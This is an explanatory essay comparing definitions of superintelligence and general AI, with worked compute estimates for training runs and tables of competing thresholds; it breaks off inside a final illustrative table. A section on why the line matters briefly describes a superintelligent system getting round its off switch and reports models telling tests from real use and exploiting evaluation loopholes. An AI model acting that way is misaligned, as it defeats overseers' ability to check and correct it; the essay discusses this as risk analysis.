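# Superintelligence: how it is defined, how it differs from general AI, and whether compute and data set the threshold

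## The words, and what goes into training a model

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that in 1965 the statistician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would rewrite itself into ever smarter versions. Today people use "superintelligence" almost entirely for AI, and they shorten artificial superintelligence to ASI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, only roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks.

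### Narrow, general and super

A chess program is narrow AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses Deep Blue as its example of progress through specialisation. A narrow system can still be very capable. The same paper counts AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, as more accurate at that task than the most capable scientists.

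General AI would be a system that could do most desk work, such as answering mail, keeping accounts, drafting contracts and repairing office software, about as well as an ordinary employee. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set the threshold at median human performance on most cognitive tasks. In their view, present models are already superhuman at many tasks but lack generality, so they expect the first general AI to be superhuman at many tasks as soon as it appears.

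Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a system that would outperform whole research fields. It would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and would take a tenth of the time or less. It would have to do this in virtually every domain of human activity, so AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not qualify. Other writers require only that the system beat the best individual humans.

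Breadth and level are separate. Deep Blue had the level only in chess, and a machine could do every kind of task without being better than an average clerk at any of them.

### How developers make a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions arranged in layers of simple connected units. Text goes in as numbers, each layer transforms the numbers, and a prediction comes out. Each connection has a strength, and these adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the strengths whenever the model makes mistakes, and that this builds up useful patterns in the network.

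DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a useful example because its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, published the figures. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one piece of text, because it contains many sub-networks and sends each piece to a few of them. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. DeepSeek placed the model three to six months behind the strongest models of the time.

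The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) prepared a collection of web pages for training and converted its 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

Training begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this across the whole body of text to reduce the loss, which is the average error of the predictions. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one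 quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. A very low loss doesn't by itself show whether the model could also run a laboratory or win a lawsuit.

Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but little training in using it for any particular job. Developers then fine-tune the base model on examples of good work and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones and penalises the bad, shifting the parameters towards whatever earned the reward. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic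 check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. With automatic checks, the model can learn methods that no human example contained. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them all, which is called distillation.

Using the finished model also takes computation. A developer can let it write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. The computation used this way is called test-time compute, and more of it can partly make up for a smaller model. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token, while V4-Pro uses 49 billion. When V4-Flash was given more test-time compute, it reached comparable results on reasoning tasks, but it still did worse on factual knowledge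 and on the harder tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report* found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (everything after pretraining) and test-time compute, and less from size alone. An estimate of how much compute an ability needs therefore has to consider pretraining, post-training and use.

### Counting the arithmetic

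The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large quantities. FLOP count the total operations performed, while engineers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

A simple rule, which Kaplan and colleagues set out, gives the compute for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

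The six comes from two passes through the network. On the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter costs two operations per token. On the backward pass it works out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the sum is

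6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The calculation counts only the 49 billion active parameters, because idle parameters do no arithmetic. Using the full 1.6 trillion would make the answer about 33 times too large. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which estimates the training compute of a range of open models, follows the same convention. The European Commission's guidelines on making such estimates (2025) include a worked example with a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations per second, and assume that training uses half of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 620 years to pretrain V4-Pro.

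The rule is an approximation that tends to underestimate compute, because it leaves out the arithmetic that grows with the length of text a model processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect that arithmetic because their models processed 1,024 tokens at a time, whereas V4-Pro can process a million. The sum above also covers only pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning. It counts one forward pass to generate an answer, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and an ordinary training step, for a total of about ten FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates.

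### Why the line matters

People who study catastrophic risk care about superintelligence because humans could lose their usual ways of controlling a system: checking its work, predicting what it will do, and switching it off if things go badly. All of these get harder as the system becomes more capable than the people overseeing it.

People would first lose the ability to check a superintelligence's work, at least for some kinds of work. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line even when no human could have found it. No comparable check exists for a military plan or a proposal to reorganise a bank, so a reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning has to take it on trust. A superintelligence could also plan better than people, just as a strong chess program can beat players who never see where the game went wrong. Deep Blue was harmless because it had no skill outside chess.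 A superintelligence would have the same kind of advantage in persuasion, programming and strategy, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likens dealing with one to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. An off switch helps only if somebody sees the need for it in time and the system has not already found a way round it.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" for an outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It also found that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so the trouble with checking AI systems begins before superintelligence.

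A system that humans could not stop is a catastrophe only if it does something they would want to stop, and defenders of the argument have to show separately that it would. A superintelligence also would not be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues point out that it would still be limited by the speed of light, that many experiments cannot be sped up, and that building things uses time, energy and materials. Still, if humans may at some point lose the ability to correct their mistakes, they have good reason to want to know roughly where that point is.

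### Performance or inputs

The first question is whether "superintelligence" describes what a system can do or what went into it. If it describes what a system can do, whether scale produces it is a separate question.

Setting a threshold by inputs is convenient because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, but nobody can test the model until it has been built. Lawmakers have used compute thresholds for more modest purposes than defining superintelligence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, though not as an absolute rule. The European Union's AI Act uses both performance and compute, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the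 capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three per cent below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission's guidelines include the compute for fine-tuning, exclude the training of any "teacher" models the developer used for distillation, and accept estimates within 30 per cent. The same model, with the same abilities, could therefore fall on either side of the threshold depending on how its compute is counted and estimated.

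Inputs also become a less reliable guide to performance as methods improve. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next small model, which uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token, at most a third of V4-Pro's 49 billion. In the company's own tests, its base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's, which the company partly credits to better selection of training data. A threshold set in parameters could therefore put the two models in different classes despite their similar scores.

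The standard definitions of superintelligence avoid the problem because they are based entirely on performance. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This definition "leaves open how the superintelligence is implemented", so it could run on networked computers or cultured brain tissue. The paper also estimates the human brain's processing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, to forecast when adequate hardware might arrive. The estimate is not part of the definition, and Bostrom says that superintelligence needs software too. The single chip in the Commission's example already exceeds the lower figure, but it has no intelligence without a trained model to run.

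Genewein and colleagues likewise put no quantity of compute or data into their definition. The claim that enough of both will produce superintelligence is therefore empirical, and it could turn out to be false. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stated it bluntly in a 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by the same step. The formula doesn't identify the step at which superintelligence begins, and no one could calculate how many steps remain without a unit of intelligence.

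*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues more carefully that progress is unlikely to stop at the level of the most capable humans, because compute and capability have risen together so far and developers can probably keep adding compute. That trend is real evidence, but it comes from existing models, and the claim is about far more capable ones. Genewein and colleagues, who work at the same company and take superintelligence seriously, leave open whether more scale would be enough or whether the final steps would require methods nobody has invented yet.

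## The comparison with humans: who, on what, and by how much

Performance-based definitions of superintelligence have always compared machines with people. Anyone who writes one has to choose which humans the system must beat, on what range of tasks, and by how much. Writers have chosen differently since 1965, so two people can agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

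### From the cleverest man to a whole research field

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compared his machine with the cleverest individual. It "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design a better machine than any person could, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, showed that the argument needs only some ability that helps a system to build systems with more of the same ability, and programming might be one.

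Chalmers also defines three levels. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Bostrom's 1998 definition kept the best individuals as the comparison group but loosened Good's "all" to "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom added that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, although they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

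Bostrom changed the wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes the new version, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" the mental performance of "humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" has replaced "the best human brains", and could mean the best people or ordinary ones. *Danger Ahead With AI* (Wilks, 2019), a lecture critical of Bostrom, quotes another version: "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This version returns to the best minds but requires superiority only in "many" domains. Bostrom himself concedes that this version is vague.

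Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superintelligence since the 1990s, grades performance one domain at a time. A subhuman system does worse than most humans, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time, and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal one does as well as anything could. He counts a system as a superintelligence only if it is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

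Yudkowsky was less strict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. A *Book Review* of it quotes their definition of superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every problem of prediction or steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). Elsewhere in the book, they say they worry about machines "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a far larger comparison group than any single human.

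The definition with the most signatures is probably the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), where an explanatory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

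OpenAI, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, has described it in two ways. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described systems that exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. Allowing the humans AI help sets a much higher bar, but Goldman's (2026) Fortune report on the paper, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, omits this condition and describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans.

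Genewein and colleagues compare the system with tens of thousands of experts working together. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence* also compares it with a group, "collective human expertise". The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Definition | Comparison group | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
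| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Chalmers, 2010: AI+ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence as a whole | Any |
| Chalmers, 2010: AI++ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence as a whole | At least the gap between that human and a mouse |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Yudkowsky's grades | All humans | All cognitive domains | Significant, except where the system is already optimal |
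| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any human | Almost every steering and prediction problem | "Much more capable" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The smartest humans, with AI to help them | Not specified | Any |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, working ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better, in a tenth of the time or less |
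| Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far" |

### How far is "far"?

Most definitions in the table express the margin with an adverb. Chalmers instead sets AI++ at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, but the threshold this gives depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that a test of intelligence gives a mouse 1 point and the most intelligent human 1,000. The gap is 999 points, so AI++ begins at 1,999, about twice the human score. If the same results are reported as logarithms to base 10, as seismologists do with earthquakes, the mouse scores 0 and the human 3, so AI++ begins at 6, which is a million points on the original scale. Both scales rank every animal, person and machine in the same order, but the second threshold is about 500 times as high as the first when both are measured in the original points.

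Chalmers notes that almost any measure on which the argument for an intelligence explosion works can be rescaled so that the argument fails, so he asks for a measure that fits our intuitive judgements of intelligence. That is reasonable, but it leaves his margin about as vague as "far".

The definitions also differ on speed. Chalmers assumes that running a mind faster, with nothing else changed, does not make it more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues include speed in their threshold, and Keep the Future Human allows a system's advantage over people to be in generality, quality, speed or some other way. A simulated lawyer who thinks a hundred times faster than the original is no closer to Chalmers's AI++, but she is closer to superintelligence under the other two definitions.

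Some tasks leave no room to outperform humans. A careful player never loses at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could at best draw. Yudkowsky's "optimal" grade covers such cases, and his book with Soares also exempts problems where nobody could do much better than humans already do.

Yudkowsky also offers a way to judge superiority without adverbs of degree. No person or group should be able to predict that a superintelligence's estimate of, say, the number of hydrogen atoms in the sun will be ten per cent too low, though the estimate need not be exact. If they could predict the error, the machine should have predicted it too and corrected the figure. People should also be unable to identify a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than its own. An observer could in principle check this by looking for people who reliably correct the machine. However, the test does not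 measure how large the machine's lead is, and nobody could apply it in time in fields where the right answer takes decades to emerge.

### A system that only ties with the experts

Would a system be superintelligent if it equaled the best living expert in every field, from tax law to organic chemistry, but surpassed none of them? It would run as a single copy at human speed, but no living person would have anything like its range.

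Compared with people field by field, an AI that equals the best human in every field only ties, with the best chemist in chemistry, the best lawyer in law, and so on. Compared person by person, it ties with the best chemist in chemistry but beats her at law, medicine, accountancy and nearly everything else, mostly by a wide margin. The same is true of everyone else, because nobody is the best at more than a few things.

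Good's definition excludes the system either way, because it requires far surpassing humans in all activities, and the system doesn't far surpass the chemist in chemistry. On Yudkowsky's grades, the system isn't strongly superhuman in any field, and strictly it isn't even weakly superhuman, since it never beats the best person in a field.

The hedged definitions are harder to apply. Bostrom's 1998 version, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and the *Statement on Superintelligence* all allow a few exceptions, with "practically every", "almost every" and "essentially all". If we compare the system with one person at a time, the chemist's own subject can be the exception, and the system qualifies. If we compare one field at a time, the system leads in none, so it doesn't come close to qualifying. The second reading is more natural and is probably what the writers meant. But a prohibition has to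 specify which reading applies, because a company that wanted to build this system would argue that the *Statement* does not cover it.

The system qualifies as superintelligent under Bostrom's 2014 definition if "humans" means ordinary people. It doesn't qualify if "humans" means the best people and the comparison is made field by field, because it only equals the best person in each field. It almost certainly qualifies as Chalmers's AI+, because any sensible overall measure would put it above every individual. It probably doesn't qualify as AI++, although that depends on the scale. It fails OpenAI's 2026 definition as long as AI helps chemists at all, because the best chemist would do better with an AI assistant than alone, and the system only equals her working alone.

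Keep the Future Human calls a machine that could take over any expert's job "full" AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for something beyond it. It acknowledges that this is a very high bar for general AI, because no human has this kind of intelligence, which is more like that of a large group of top experts combined. Genewein and colleagues also place such a system below their bar for ASI, but write that it would "arguably" be a form of artificial superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of general AI and ASI.

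The comparison also depends on whether it counts one copy of a system or many. Software is easy to duplicate, and a computer can run it faster. Fifty thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 500,000 expert-years of work in one year, as much as 50,000 human experts do in ten. Good (1962) noted in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that machines can also exchange information directly, which is faster than the speech human committees depend on. With good coordination, the copies might well meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, even if no single copy is better than the best human at anything.

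Whether that makes one superintelligence or a large crowd of experts depends partly on definitions. Good wrote that with tight enough communication it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Genewein and colleagues accept that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances, and they compare it with large groups of people to avoid arguing about where an individual ends. Their standard is the best result that humans could achieve if either the best individual or a group of the ideal size were chosen from the entire population. The choice of size matters for a task like writing a novel, where 30,000 authors would probably do worse than one.

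### Why the experts have to use 2010 technology

People can do more with better tools and education. An engineer with a computer can design bridges that they couldn't design with a slide rule. If the threshold for superintelligence is whatever humans can do, it rises as their tools improve, including AI systems. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, so nothing could ever count as superintelligent.

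Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their experts to the technology and cultural resources of 2010, such as the textbooks of the time. The group is meant to be as large as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. With 30,000 people, the total comes to 300,000 years of expert work, and the system has to do reliably better within a year. The limits also mean that the group could not first build a superintelligence and then use it to solve the problem. Researchers around the world worked on AI throughout the 2010s, starting from the tools of 2010, and did not produce a superintelligence, which supports this claim.

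Nobody can run this contest, because 30,000 experts can't unlearn what they have learned since 2010. The best substitute is to look at what whole fields failed to do over a similar period. AI has already done better on some problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, with a machine-checked proof. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians had worked on both questions for much longer than ten years. But these are only a few problems, and the definition requires "virtually all tasks and domains", so today's systems fall short of it largely in breadth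 and reliability.

The drawback of fixing the date is that the standard stays the same while people's tools improve. By 2040, a system might count as a superintelligence because it beats the imaginary experts of 2010, yet still lose to an ordinary company using the software of 2040. I still think a fixed date is the better choice because it lets people in different years mean the same thing by the word. Anyone who wants to compare a system with the workers of 2040 can do that separately.

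Chalmers uses a similar device for a different reason. Drugs, genetic changes or brain implants might one day make people far more intelligent, and if AI were compared with those people, the threshold for AI+ would rise as they improved. He therefore sets the baseline at current human standards and counts anyone whose thinking depends partly on non-biological components as artificial.

The remaining question is whether the people in the comparison may use ordinary tools. Erler and Müller describe a common distinction between enhancing a person and giving the person a tool. A calculator, for example, does the multiplication for us but doesn't make us better at mathematics. On that view, a fair contest might allow people only their own brains. But hardly any expert works that way, and testing structural engineers without computers would show little about what they can do. Genewein and colleagues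 let people keep their tools and fix only the date.

OpenAI's 2026 definition compares the system with the smartest humans assisted by AI, but it doesn't specify a date or which AI they use. If they use the system being tested, they can always submit its answers unchanged, so it could outperform them only if they made those answers worse. If they use an older model, the threshold depends on which one, and it rises whenever a better assistant comes out. Naming a particular model would solve the problem.

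Without such a detail, it is hard to judge OpenAI's claim that the transition to superintelligence has already begun. According to The Decoder, the company's evidence is that frontier systems have gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours. This is real progress, but it doesn't show whether AI beats people who are using AI.

Genewein and colleagues considered but rejected a related definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent when it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. The definition has some appeal because it needs no date or imaginary experts. One could test a system with and without human help and compare the scores.

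One of their objections is that the bar could be much too high. A system might be far ahead of any research field of 2010 and still not qualify, as long as people working with it could improve its results a little. If AI greatly amplifies what people can do, that could remain the case well into what most people would call superintelligence.

They also think the idea wrongly suggests that people would no longer be needed. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they would still have to use the system to make things that humans find useful and worthwhile. An architect may be far better than her clients at designing houses, but they still have to tell her how they want to live. This objection is partly about the word "obsolescence", so a more neutral name would weaken it, but a new name would not affect the point about how high the bar is.

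### Which domains, and who chooses them?

Almost every definition in the table covers "all" tasks or nearly all, but none lists them. Bostrom's 1998 paper names three abilities and leaves the rest open. His 2014 phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest. Genewein and colleagues take it to be human interest and activity, so a task that matters only to bats doesn't count. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid a list by dividing intelligence into prediction and steering, but someone still has to decide which predictions and outcomes to test.

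The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes for readers of Bostrom's book, gives several options for which tasks to compare: anything a person can be paid for, anything a person is good for, or only mental tasks, possibly including daydreaming. Paid work is the easiest to measure but can give silly results. Most people once worked in farming and machines have since replaced nearly all of them, so farm machinery might already count as human-level AI on that test. Employers might also replace people with AI that does a worse job because it is much cheaper, which would not show that the AI has superior ability.

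A very broad theoretical answer is to include every task that a computer could in principle represent. Genewein and colleagues refer to a score of this kind (discussed in the section on measurement), but only as a loose guide to what intelligence means over wider and wider sets of tasks. They acknowledge that the set may be too broad and suggest restricting it to tasks of current or future human interest. This could mean excluding the other tasks or giving them less weight. The restriction brings the definition closer to what most people mean, but it requires predicting what people will care about.

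Whoever writes the list also has to divide human activity into domains, and the division can change the result. Suppose a list has 100 domains and a system far exceeds humans in all of them except caring for people. It passes in 99 per cent of the domains, which sounds like "virtually all". If a nurse then divides caring into 20 skills, such as calming a frightened child and noticing that a patient is hiding pain, the system passes in 99 domains out of 119. That is 83 per cent, too few to call "virtually all", although the system's abilities haven't changed.

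The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a sensible reply to worries of this sort. If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, nobody can say which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart. This reply works when one side's lead is overwhelming, because almost any way of counting gives the same answer. It helps less near the threshold, where an exact definition would be most useful.

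The abilities of present systems vary widely across domains. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes systems that can beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but are still "spikey", with serious weaknesses. This unevenness might persist at much higher levels of ability. *Keep the Future Human* points out that different abilities tend to correlate in people, though imperfectly, and may correlate quite differently in AI. Genewein and colleagues also expect that progress may be uneven, with profiles that stay jagged compared with people's.

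Read literally, Good's "all" seems far too strict, because it would exclude a machine that cured cancer and proved every open conjecture but told worse jokes than the best comedian. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an octopus may be better than we are at controlling eight arms, but they still find it obvious that humans are the more general thinkers. The words "virtually", "practically" and "essentially" in other definitions allow for narrow exceptions like these.

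But a failure may be more serious if much other work depends on the missing skill. A list of domains might include "keeping track of things" as a single entry, yet a system that couldn't keep track of a project for more than a week would fail at building a hospital, running a company and fighting a long lawsuit, however well it did each week's work.

Under the bar that Genewein and colleagues set, lacking one skill that accounts for a tenth of the work can cancel almost any advantage in the other nine tenths. Suppose human experts would complete a drug trial in ten years, so the system has to finish within one. Suppose also that recruiting patients takes one of those ten years, that the system can't do it, and that nothing else can go on meanwhile. People then have to do the recruiting, which still takes a year. If the system does the remaining nine years of work ten times as fast, the trial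 takes 1.9 years, which is too long. Even if it did the rest instantly, the trial would take exactly a year. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need humans to become economic bottlenecks for this kind of reason, and they think this would increase the pressure to automate those tasks.

The gap may matter much less to someone worried about losing control of AI. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that seeing the danger doesn't require an exact ranking of minds, only the recognition that AI will eventually surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance. A system that was hopeless at comforting the sick but better than any human organisation at hacking, planning and persuasion would fail most of the definitions in the table, but people might still be unable to switch it off.

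## Where general AI ends and superintelligence begins

The gap between general AI and superintelligence depends on how both are defined. Definitions of general AI vary as much as those of superintelligence, so some pairs of definitions leave a wide gap and others leave almost none.

### What counts as general AI

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in an article about military technology. He applied it to systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines general AI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

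A lot of money has depended on how general AI (AGI) is defined. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 to help build AGI. A new agreement in October 2025 let Microsoft keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, and required a panel of experts to verify the declaration. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention reports that the two companies had also treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

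The charter's definition suggests something to measure. But in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also think a definition based on economic value may require people to deploy the system. For example, a system might be able to handle house sales perfectly but earn nothing because the law allows only licensed solicitors to handle them.

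Morris and colleagues propose a grid called "Levels of AGI", with rows for performance and columns for breadth. A narrow system does one task or a small set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid's examples are from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
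| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

The gap between the top two rows is larger than it looks. Among 100,000 skilled programmers, 1,000 would still outperform a system at the 99th percentile, whereas a superhuman system would outperform all of them. A system that tied with the best living expert in every field would be in the fourth row, because the top row requires beating those experts.

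A general system must perform at a given level on "most" cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues don't specify a percentage, but they expect it to be very high, though below 100. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the grid for having only two degrees of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they propose five. A system at the fourth degree operates across most human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth can do every cognitive task that humans can.

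Hendrycks and colleagues define general AI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 to count as general AI.

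| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are for past models, and in August 2026 the project's own page still listed nothing newer, so it doesn't show how close current models are. The old scores do show how uneven progress was. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, a score that hadn't changed in two years.

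Genewein and colleagues equate their threshold, the median human on most cognitive tasks, with the "Competent" row of the grid. The two thresholds can differ, because the grid compares a system only with people who have the relevant skill. Most adults can't program, so a system that writes one short working program beats the median adult, but it has to match the median programmer to be "Competent".

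*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison group between the two, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks and tools under the same conditions, then plot where each system falls in the human range on each faculty. The paper illustrates this method with invented systems.

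These thresholds are far apart. Morris and colleagues think the definition in OpenAI's charter best matches their "Exceptional" row, two rows above the one that Genewein and colleagues use. A system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on everything would comfortably meet Genewein and colleagues' definition but fall short of OpenAI's.

### More of the same, or something new?

On the grid, superintelligence is the last row of the general column. The tasks stay the same while performance rises, so superintelligence differs from general AI in degree. Genewein and colleagues also treat the two as regions of a continuous scale and see no need for a precise boundary between them. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, likewise told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Scientific American, September 2026).

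Other writers describe a difference in kind. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines a superintelligence as a system that surpasses humans in virtually all domains and "can potentially set its own goals". But goal-setting is a poor way to distinguish superintelligence from general AI, because ordinary people set their own goals, and a system could outperform every research institute while working only on what people ask of it.

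Morris and colleagues suggest a better candidate for the boundary, even though their grid ranks systems by degree. A superhuman system might have skills that people lack altogether, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, and so would by definition outperform every human at them. But a non-human skill can't be enough to make something superintelligent, because bats can echolocate and present AI systems also have such skills. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perceiving a scene by lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

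Much of this disagreement depends on how people describe the task. Suppose the best forecasters can predict rain ten days ahead and an AI system can predict it sixty days ahead. A meteorologist might call this the same task done better, while a farmer choosing in March what to plant would say the system does something no forecaster can do. A large enough difference in degree has the practical effects of a difference in kind, so a definition based on degree leaves out little.

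### Why the first general AI would already be superhuman at some things

Suppose the median human scores 100 and the best human scores 200 on each of five abilities, and a system improves by 20 points a year on all of them.

| Ability | Today | In four years |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 200 | 280 |
| Programming | 180 | 260 |
| Writing | 160 | 240 |
| Planning | 60 | 140 |
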